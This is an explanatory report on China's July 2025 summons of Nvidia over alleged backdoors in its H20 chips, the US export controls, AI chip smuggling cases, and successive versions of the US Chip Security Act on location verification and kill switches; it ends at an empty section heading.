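# Chinese allegations of backdoors in Nvidia chips and US proposals to track them

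## What is the H20, and why would anyone want to track AI chips?

The H20 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, made for customers in China. Nvidia gave it less computing power than its best products to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet and data security regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned the company over fears that outsiders could track H20s and switch them off remotely. Members of the US Congress had already proposed a law to make exported AI chips easier to trace if they were diverted. The lawmakers were worried about smuggling, which began before the H20 dispute and mostly involves more powerful chips.

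### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a processor that does a great many simple calculations at the same time. Most of the work inside an AI model is multiplying big tables of numbers, which an accelerator does far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Nvidia's accelerators grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), and people still call them GPUs.

Buyers use these chips for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, the running of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, limits inference. Large developers also wire thousands of chips together, so the speed of the links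 between them (interconnect bandwidth) matters too.

### How the export rules shaped the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers American export controls. It decides which goods need a licence for which destinations, rules on applications, and investigates people who ship goods without a required licence. In October 2022 it introduced broad controls on advanced chips bound for China. BIS said it wanted to keep the chips from serving China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", as well as its intelligence-gathering and surveillance (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

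The controls require a licence to sell China chips above certain thresholds, but generally not chips below them. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded the thresholds, so the company sold China slower versions, the A800 and H800, that did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS closed this gap in October 2023, partly by setting thresholds for total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is roughly the number of calculations a chip does each second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works on. Performance density relates that figure to the chip's area. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the A800 and H800 among the products that needed a licence from then on.

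Nvidia's next attempt was the H20, a cut-down chip from the Hopper generation, which also includes the H100 and the later H200. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to IFP. But the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could leave that high. Shortly before the launch, chip analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that one of Nvidia's three new chips for China (the H20, the L20 and the L2) would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The H20 is therefore poor for training but rather good for inference.

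Chinese companies wanted the H20. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025. Those chips have about as much raw computing power as 220,000 H100s.

### From April to August 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need an export licence for China. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, gives the official reason as the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds had not limited. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the supercomputer concern came from the H20's fast connections, which makes sense,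 since a buyer can make up for modest chips by linking many of them. At the same time, the Commerce Department restricted the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and eventually booked $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter.

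US policy reversed in mid-July. While its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting Washington and Beijing, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. The press generally took this as the end of the ban. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, wrote that the Trump administration had "lifted the block" about two weeks before the CAC's summons. But Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* dates the licences to August, so the CAC summoned Nvidia after Washington had agreed in principle to the sales but before it had licensed them.

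Opinion in Washington was also divided. Tang reported that three days before the summons, a group of Democratic senators wrote to the commerce secretary with their "grave concerns", arguing that the H20 would give China capabilities that its own chips could not. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had already objected.

BIS decides what may be exported from the United States, and the CAC has no role in that licensing. The CAC is responsible for the security of networks and data inside China, and said it summoned Nvidia to protect Chinese users. A summons (*yuetan*) is a formal meeting at which a Chinese regulator requires a company to explain itself. It is not a penalty, but a company that wants to keep selling in China can hardly ignore one.

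The August licences let Nvidia sell certain H20 products to certain Chinese customers, and US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue. Nvidia made about $60 million in sales under the licences, little more than 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the April rule was imposed.

### Smuggled servers and dummy servers

Export controls make the best chips scarce in China, where Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Smugglers usually rely on diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a country or user that its export authorisation does not allow. A company in a third country orders the chips, which are then shipped on to China.

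The largest American prosecution so far illustrates how this can work. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to unlawfully divert servers containing Nvidia chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company that built the servers; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies the company as Super Micro Computer.

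Prosecutors allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped them through Taiwan to the company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Forged paperwork satisfied Super Micro's compliance staff, and thousands of non-working replicas were meant to pass for the real servers when those staff came to check. The men allegedly later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer on them to move labels and serial-number stickers.

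The pass-through company in this case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the amount smuggled, but the Justice Department has quantified the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. Prosecutors also allege that "most" of the servers ended up there, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

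Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw still denied the charges then, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

Other known cases are much smaller. Gerut reports that prosecutors in Florida described a fake property company that got 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch AI calculates that all the public allegations through 2025 add up to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. It estimates the true total at 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. I would not rely on the middle figure, but even the low end of the range is a lot of chips.

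BIS has few people to police this trade. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained", although the administration has since asked Congress for money to double the workforce. The replicas in the Super Micro case also show the weakness of visual inspection, which relies on boxes, labels and serial numbers. A message sent over the internet could distinguish a working chip from a dead replica, because only the working chip can answer.

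Location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is where its seller or regulator expects it to be. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also found significant shortcomings, which it said the debate had neglected.

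The case for tracking chips applies less clearly to the H20. The controlled chips Freifeld lists from the Super Micro indictment, the B200, H100 and H200, are all more powerful. An H20 sold under licence to a company in Shanghai is supposed to be in Shanghai, so a location check would catch it only if it moved to a place or user outside the licence.

### Five things that "tracking" and "backdoor" can mean

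A backdoor, in the sense used here, is a hidden, deliberately built way to access or control a device without its owner's consent. Whether something counts therefore depends on who built it and what the owner knew, as well as on what it does. The dispute over Nvidia's chips often runs together five different things:

| What happens | What an outsider gains | Is it a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reports its location | Knowledge of where it is, perhaps only roughly | Only if the maker hid the function and the owner did not agree to it |
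| The chip sends telemetry | Data about its operation, such as temperature, use or network address | Only on the same conditions |
| Someone disables the chip remotely (a kill switch) | Power to stop it working | Only on the same conditions; an openly declared switch is not one |
| Someone copies the user's data | The models or documents that the chip is processing | Yes, if the maker secretly built in the means |
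| An attacker exploits an accidental vulnerability | Possibly any of the above | No, because nobody built the flaw on purpose |

A location function that US law required and Nvidia advertised would thus fall outside the definition. A Chinese buyer might still reasonably refuse it, but they would be objecting to open surveillance by a foreign government. Telemetry overlaps with location reporting, because a network address often shows roughly where a machine is.

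Engineers can build a way to locate a chip without building a way to disable it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, treats these as separate functions in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, but it also suggests that regulators might lock or slow chips found in forbidden places once suitable mechanisms exist. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably wonder whether tracking chips would lead to disabling them.

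Some tracking uses devices placed in the shipment rather than in the chip. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments that they thought likely to be diverted, according to unnamed sources in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The buyer has not agreed to these trackers, but a tracker in the packaging gives nobody access to the processor, so Nvidia could truthfully deny having built a backdoor into a chip shipped with one.

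Accidental vulnerabilities are the hardest of the five to distinguish from the others in practice. An engineer could disguise a backdoor as a programming mistake, and an outside examiner might see only the mistake. Finding a flaw in an Nvidia product therefore does not show whether it was deliberate.

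## What did China's internet regulator accuse Nvidia of?

In a one-paragraph statement on its website on 31 July 2025, the CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American experts considered the technology to track and disable Nvidia's chips mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks in the H20 and hand over supporting material, but offered no evidence of its own. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a post in the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes a full English translation.

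### The statement, claim by claim

The CAC first claimed that serious security issues in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It did not describe the issues or name anyone who had found them. This claim was about Nvidia's computing chips in general, and the CAC mentioned the H20 only in its last sentence. Xinhua, the state news agency, softened the claim for English readers. Its article *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks", which makes it sound as if the CAC was passing on other people's suspicions.

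The second claim, that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, is true. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate bill the same month, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN mentioned in *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025). But a proposal to require a feature is poor evidence that chips already have it. If anything, it suggests that the lawmakers thought nobody was tracking the chips yet.

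The CAC did not cite the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, but both Geopolitechs and Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) mention it as context. The plan recommended that officials explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. A Chinese regulator may well have wondered from the word "existing" which of these features chips already had.

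The third claim matters most, and its meaning depends on the translation. In Geopolitechs' version, American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". This could mean only that engineers know how to build such functions, or it could mean that the chips Chinese companies have bought already contain them. Some English-language reports chose the second meaning. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a news story in which the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. The Chinese business magazine Caixin went further in *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025), reporting that the CAC had "asserted" that technologies built into the H20 gave it a backdoor vulnerability.

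The CAC itself did not go that far. It came closest in its final sentence, where it required Nvidia to explain "the security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China. The CAC may have been assuming that the backdoors exist, or asking whether they do. Because it mentioned both vulnerabilities and backdoors, it also did not make clear whether it suspected Nvidia of carelessness or sabotage.

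The CAC did not name a flaw, test, laboratory or expert. It did not describe any case of someone tracking an H20 in China or switching one off. It did not tell Nvidia to stop selling the chip or Chinese companies to stop using it, and it set no public deadline for the explanation. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a remote way to access or control them.

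### Who were the American experts?

The German technology site heise wrote in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) that it was unclear which experts the CAC meant, and that it knew of no confirmation that the technologies were in place.

The most likely candidate is Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025), Foster said that the technology to track chips after their sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that independent technical experts agreed.

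Two Chinese state outlets also connected Foster to the CAC's claim about American experts. On the day of the summons, CGTN put his remark directly after the claim. Ten days later, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) credited him with the view that the technology was mature. The article was by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

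This is still an inference. Foster is a lawmaker, and the CAC mentioned lawmakers and experts separately, so the experts it meant may have been the specialists Reuters consulted. One of them, Tim Fist of IFP, a former engineer, said such tracking would show roughly which country a chip was in.

If the Reuters story was the source, the CAC overstated it, because nobody in the story called remote shutdown mature. Foster wanted rules on checking where chips are and on preventing unlicensed chips from booting up. Only the location checks were readily available. Reuters described preventing chips from booting as "more technologically complex to implement", and Foster was still planning to ask chip makers how they would do it.

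The CAC could have found more support for the shutdown claim in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS proposed mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce export controls, and noted that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel already had many of the necessary features. One mechanism was an operating licence, under which a security module on the chip would need a fresh key from the manufacturer or a regulator at regular intervals. The module would block the chip from operating without a valid key, so whoever issued the keys could disable the chip by withholding one. CNAS also thought firmware updates could put early versions of this on exported chips in the short term.

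In that proposal, CNAS was describing something that the United States should develop, although a Chinese official would not have had to distort it much to find it alarming. CNAS wrote that current AI chips had some but not all of the components, and that existing security features would need strengthening to withstand a capable attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to provide adequate hardware security. It also rejected secret monitoring and "back doors", preferring checks that users would know about.

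American experts had indeed said that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking. For remote shutdown, they had described a plausible design and some of its parts. Neither source reported that Nvidia had installed a working off switch in the H20 or any other chip. Whether it could have done so secretly is a separate technical question.

### The legal basis for the summons

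The CAC cited the "relevant provisions" of three laws without giving article numbers. Geopolitechs identifies the articles that allow officials to summon companies, as they stood in July 2025:

| Law | Article | Whom officials may summon | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 56 | The head of a network operator | Significant security risks in a network, or a security incident |
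| Data Security Law | 44 | Organisations or individuals | Significant security risks in data processing |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 64 | The head of an organisation that processes personal information | Significant risks in that processing, or a security incident involving personal information |

Under all three, officials can require the company to fix the problem. The third law also lets them make it hire a professional auditor.

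These articles suit a social media company better than a chip maker, because a Chinese firm that installs H20s in its own data centre runs the network and processes the data itself. The CAC may have taken a broad view of Nvidia's role, since the company also supplies software for its chips, but it gave no explanation. The articles also apply when officials discover significant risks. By invoking them, the CAC implied that it had discovered some, but the only grounds it published were the lawmakers' proposals and the experts' remarks.

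The possible fines were small compared with Nvidia's sales. The maximum for a company under Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law is about $70,000, roughly what Nvidia made from H20 sales every two minutes in the quarter when Washington imposed its April licence rule. Article 60 covers companies that fail to deal promptly with flaws in their products or to tell users about them. Officials first issue a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if harm results, they can fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, and the managers responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

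A summons may also lead to nothing. Chinese officials summoned Walmart in March 2025 but took no further action, according to *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), a commentary based on a newsletter for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group.

### How a formal review differs: the Micron case

Nvidia had more to fear from a cybersecurity review, a formal procedure that China established in April 2020. Some companies have to apply for one, such as online platforms that hold personal information on more than a million users and want to list their shares abroad. Officials can also start a review themselves. Thirteen ministries take part, including the public security and state security ministries. If these ministries believe that a product may affect national security, the Cybersecurity Review Office asks the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission for approval to begin a review.

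A review can end in a ruling that affects buyers, as Micron's did. On 31 March 2023 the CAC announced a review of the company, a large American maker of memory chips, saying it wanted to protect the supply chain of China's critical information infrastructure and prevent hidden product problems from causing security risks. On 21 May it ruled that Micron had failed the review.

Operators of critical infrastructure, which Geopolitechs describes as mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to stop buying from Micron, and some had to remove its products from their supply chains. Private companies that weren't critical infrastructure operators also became wary, and Micron's revenue in China fell considerably. The damage was serious enough that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer took part in negotiations with the Chinese government.

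Nvidia's situation in July 2025 was much less serious. Chinese officials had not publicly mentioned a review, and the CAC was asking only for an explanation and documents. Geopolitechs wrote that Nvidia had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator, but that a formal review was likely if Nvidia failed and the US kept pushing for location verification.

In 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, which has official backing, called for a comprehensive review of Intel's products, citing recurring vulnerabilities and high failure rates. The government had still taken no substantial action when the regulator summoned Nvidia.

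### What state media added

Chinese officials had been warning about foreign chips before they summoned Nvidia. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security posted on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It said manufacturers could use these to turn on cameras and microphones or collect data in the background, and suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems. The warning concerned foreign technology in general, but it would have prepared Chinese readers for the accusation ten days later.

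The first reactions to the summons were fairly careful. On 1 August, the state-run newspaper China Daily interviewed two Chinese technology specialists, neither of whom claimed to know that the H20 had a backdoor. The article was republished as CTILS's *China shows zero tolerance for chip backdoor risks in Nvidia probe* (2025). Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, said Nvidia would be digging its own grave if its chips really had backdoor risks. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry association, considered tracking functions technically viable and said they would badly damage Nvidia's business if the company used them.

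A more aggressive commentary, "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", appeared the same day. It demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. It also called on Jensen Huang to act on his words, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*. The commentary discussed trust and the duties of foreign companies but added no technical evidence to the CAC's case.

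Meng Fanzhe, an editor in the commentary section of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, posted this commentary on the section's WeChat account, with a chatty video version and an invitation to leave comments. Media around the world attributed it to the newspaper, whose commentaries can signal the leadership's views, but the China Media Project points out that the paper never printed it. Meng also did not use the title "People's Daily commentator", which the paper reserves for its most authoritative pieces. The China Media Project compares the post to an attack dog. The post was official in the sense that a party newspaper published it, but it is weak evidence that China's leaders had concluded the H20 was unsafe.

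Yuyuan Tantian made the most detailed technical case, on 10 August. It described three ways to put a backdoor in an H20:

- **A circuit in the power supply.** Nvidia could add a circuit to the module that manages the chip's power. Once the chip had run for a set time, or reached a certain temperature or voltage, the circuit would cut the power or make the voltage unstable.
- **A check at start-up.** Nvidia could alter the firmware that starts the chip, so that it looked for an approved location or a valid authorisation. If the check failed, the chip would refuse to start, lose some features or run more slowly.
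- **A software update.** Users of Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, the company's programming platform, and must install updates to get its newest features. An update could carry an instruction that activated a hidden function. With an internet connection, the software could also report the chip's location, copy files, record keystrokes or capture the screen.

An unnamed expert from the threat intelligence centre of Qianxin, a Chinese security company, told Yuyuan Tantian that a disabling circuit would be relatively easy to add during production, but expensive. Software, alone or combined with hardware, would be more flexible. Yuyuan Tantian also made a fair point about opportunity, arguing that the H20 was a convenient target because Nvidia sold it almost exclusively to China, so an off switch would cause no collateral damage elsewhere.

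The article did not report that anyone had found one of these mechanisms in an H20. Its example for the power circuit was a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use. A chip in constant use would reach that limit in three weeks, and Chinese companies had been running H20s for more than a year, so that timer evidently did not exist. A timer would also not be a remote shutdown, because nobody would need to send the chip a signal. The other two routes are closer to what the CAC described, but the article established only that they were possible, which would be grounds for Chinese users to distrust any chip whose designer they did not trust.

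Yuyuan Tantian also misused its American sources. It described Foster's bill as a plan to make companies install backdoors, although a tracking function required by a public law would hardly be hidden. It summarised the CNAS report at length but left out the passage rejecting backdoors.

The account then discussed a CNAS proposal to reward chip makers for developing security features, for instance by relaxing export limits for lower-risk customers in China. It recast this as an offer to exempt companies that installed backdoors, and said it was worrying that the US had just allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again, implying that Nvidia might have traded a backdoor for its licences. The account gave no evidence of such a deal, and Nvidia had designed the H20 before CNAS made the proposal in January 2024. A later firmware update could in principle have added a backdoor, but the account did not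 identify one.

Besides raising security concerns, Yuyuan Tantian argued that the H20 had about 20% of the H100's computing power and could not train the largest models. It also calculated that the chip performed about 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, below the 0.5 trillion set by a Chinese energy-saving standard. The article concluded that consumers could choose not to buy such a chip. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that Nvidia did not immediately respond.

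### Has the CAC published a finding?

As of early December 2026, the CAC has apparently not released a finding, a test result or any other evidence about the H20, or announced a formal review of it. Nvidia's submission is not public either.

The last clear news of the inquiry came on 22 August 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had sent the Chinese government a response, which Huang hoped would "be sufficient". Huang said that the accusation had surprised the company and that it was still discussing the matter with Beijing. The CAC has not said publicly whether the response satisfied it.

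The regulator may have found something and kept it secret, for example to avoid revealing how its experts examine chips. It may also never have thought it had found a backdoor. Chen's unnamed sources close to the CAC said the regulator was worried that the United States might remotely disable Nvidia chips in the future, and that the regulator wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip companies. Chen's forecast in the same piece that H20 sales in China would remain strong turned out to be badly wrong. But the sources' explanation fits the July statement well, since the CAC's only specific points were about what American lawmakers wanted and what American experts thought possible.

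Chinese authorities acted before any public finding. By 12 August they had spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

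## What would the US chip-tracking bills require?

The CAC complained about a proposal by US lawmakers, the Chip Security Act, which would make the US Commerce Department require some way of detecting the diversion of exported AI chips. No known version requires a kill switch, although the one before Congress at the time of the summons could have led to one. That version did not cover the H20, which falls just below the performance thresholds the bill relies on. Congress has not passed the act, but in early December 2026 was close to including it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

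### The first version, from May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which has the same central clause. Reuters reported that Foster helped lead the House bill.

The central clause would have given the commerce secretary 180 days from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip before it was exported, moved from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a country. The secretary could have required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so chip makers would not have had to invent new ones. The secretary would have decided which techniques were feasible.

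The bill allowed the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or some kind of physical security, as long as it verified the chip's location.

Companies with export licences would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it, including by trying to fake its location. Commerce would have been allowed to check the location and ownership of exported chips itself. It could also have kept a worldwide register of where each chip was and who was using it, but would not have been required to.

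The bill would also require Commerce and the Defense Department to study, within a year, what other mechanisms chips should have. The study would cover ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing), and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If the secretary considered any of these appropriate, Commerce would have to make them compulsory within two years of finishing the study.

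For each method, the study had to estimate the cost, the effect on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities. The sponsors evidently accepted that a security feature might give attackers a new way into a chip. That risk is also a reason for foreign buyers to be wary of such features.

They also presented tracking as a way to export more chips, arguing in the bill's opening section that if the United States could detect smuggling more easily, it could relax some controls and send larger shipments to more partner countries.

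### How lawmakers rewrote it

Congressional staff had produced a less strict draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) by 15 July, about two weeks before the CAC summoned Nvidia. Huizenga then prepared a similar text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to add to that year's defence bill. The amendment was plainly unfinished and still contained a drafting question about what record the companies would have to help maintain. It also gave Commerce two years to complete a study but only one year to report the results.

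The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants stricter rules, quotes the main clauses in full. Huizenga offered the next version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026), on 28 June, again for the defence bill.

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
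|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for the main requirement** | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a report after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270 |
| **What the mechanism must do** | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether a chip has illegally reached a country of concern | The same, in line with the report's recommendations |
| **Accepted mechanisms** | Any kind that verifies location | Inspections, certification, pings or others | Inspections, pings or others | Inspections, certification, pings or others |
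| **Duty to report** | Licence holders report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce must require reports when a check cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require such reports |
| **Study of further mechanisms** | Within one year; Commerce must impose those it finds appropriate | Within two years in the August draft; Commerce must impose those it identifies | Within two years; Commerce may impose them | Within two years, then yearly for three years; Commerce may impose them |

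The biggest change to the bill was the list of accepted mechanisms, which from July 2025 let a company comply without adding anything to the chip. Inspectors could periodically visit the approved site and count the chips. An American company that ran its own data centre abroad could certify that it still had all of them, if Commerce was satisfied that it kept continuous and secure control. Alternatively, the chip could answer pings, which are signed messages from a server at a known location. The timing of the exchange limits how far away the chip can be. Commerce could also approve other methods.

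The June 2026 amendment sets stricter requirements for companies that choose certification, which must control the repair and disposal of the chips as well as their operation. Without those controls, a smuggler could report working chips as broken and sell them. The amendment also lets Commerce accept attestations from other organisations that the department considers reliable.

A Chinese company with covered chips in its own data centre probably couldn't use the certification route, because no American company would control the chips. Commerce would then have to choose between inspections, pings and any other method it was willing to accept. A Chinese regulator might object to on-site inspections by Americans about as much as to chips that respond to an American server.

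Rehman's main complaint about inspections is that the committee's text calls them "periodic" and does not say they should be random or at short notice. Someone who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The Super Micro prosecution supports this concern, since the defendants allegedly had dummy servers ready for the people who came to check. But "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could still require them in its regulations.

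The mechanism's aim also narrowed in 2026. Under the first bill, it was meant to check whether a chip was at its approved location, and the reporting duty covered chips that had gone to a different user in the same country. The later texts focus on whether chips have illegally reached a "destination of concern", which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A rough location is often enough for that. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, Commerce mainly needs to know that it is not in China.

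A country-level location check works less well for chips that the United States has licensed for China. Such a chip is already legally in a country of concern, and the check would show the same result if its owner handed it to the Chinese military. The June amendment also covers transfers within a country, and inspections could reveal a missing chip, but its central test is better suited to detecting smuggling through third countries.

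The June text also lets Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies, depending on the risk of diversion. Commerce must explain how the rules would work in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders (China has both), and be flexible where those laws make it necessary.

Commerce may also waive requirements that put an undue burden on American competitiveness. To do so, the secretary must consult three other departments, find that the requirement is inconsistent with US national security interests, and conclude that other export-control powers have not dealt with the problem of uncontrolled foreign chips. The secretary must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Chip companies that fear losing foreign customers to rivals whose chips are not tracked would presumably press for this waiver.

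### When would a company have to report a missing chip?

The 2025 versions would have required a licence holder to report a problem if it obtained credible information about one, so a company that learned little about its customers would have had little to report. Location checks would have given it more information, but a chip that stopped responding might not have counted as credible information that it had been diverted.

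The March 2026 committee text reversed this. Commerce would have to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* been illegally diverted to a country of concern. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report. The owner would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which matters because chips also stop responding when they break, lose their internet connection or sit in storage.

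Such reports would be useful to BIS even if most turned out to be innocent. Tim Fist of IFP told Reuters in May 2025 that the bureau "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are overseas. Location checks would at least let it separate chips that are probably where they should be from those that need investigation.

Three months later, the June amendment weakened the reporting duty. The committee's text called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, while the amendment calls for one that "may include" it. If Congress passes the June wording, exporters will need a mechanism for detecting diversion, but Commerce could decide not to make them report any diversion they find. Commerce would still have its general power to demand the information it needs for its own records. BIS is short of staff, so a requirement for automatic reports could matter a good deal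 in practice.

### Could any version lead to a kill switch?

The May 2025 bill did not mention kill switches, but the study it ordered included "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would cover slowing them down or switching them off. If the secretary had considered such a method appropriate, Commerce would have had to require it on new exports, without another vote in Congress. With a year for the study and two years for the rule, this could have happened about three years after the act became law.

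Under the plan Foster outlined to Reuters, Commerce would have had six months to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from booting up. The bill he then helped introduce kept the six-month deadline for tracking, but would require only a study of methods that might change how a smuggled chip works.

By the end of August 2025, even that part of the study had been removed. The July and August drafts also added a clause saying that the bill should not be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The June 2026 amendment contains nearly the same clause. None of the provisions that Rehman quotes from the March committee text would require a kill switch either.

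The clause prevents anyone from arguing that Congress has ordered a kill switch, but it doesn't bar Commerce from requiring one or Nvidia from building one. Under the June text, Commerce must still study methods to prevent "unauthorized use", and it may require the improvements it considers appropriate. An official might argue that disabling a stolen chip prevents its unauthorized use, though a company could reasonably reply that Congress had specifically said it was not asking for this. Lawmakers could have settled the matter by barring Commerce from requiring a kill switch, but so far they have not done so.

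The answer for each version is therefore as follows:

- **May 2025:** no mandate and no ban, with a route by which Commerce could have had to require a way to disable smuggled chips.
- **July and August 2025:** no mandate, and a clause against reading one into the bill.
- **March 2026:** no mandate in the main clauses.
- **June 2026:** no mandate, and the same kind of clause as in the 2025 drafts, but still no outright ban.

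When the CAC made its accusation on 31 July 2025, the bill formally before Congress was still the May version, and the gentler July text was only a draft. The CAC described the bill fairly by attributing "tracking and location" to the lawmakers and "remote shutdown" to American experts. It could also have cited the bill's clause on modifying smuggled chips, which would have supported its concerns better than unnamed experts' remarks.

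Foster still plans to propose operating licences for chips, in a separate bill in 2027. If that bill follows the CNAS design, in which a chip stops working without a new key, it would be much closer than the Chip Security Act to what the CAC says it fears.

### Did the bill cover the H20?

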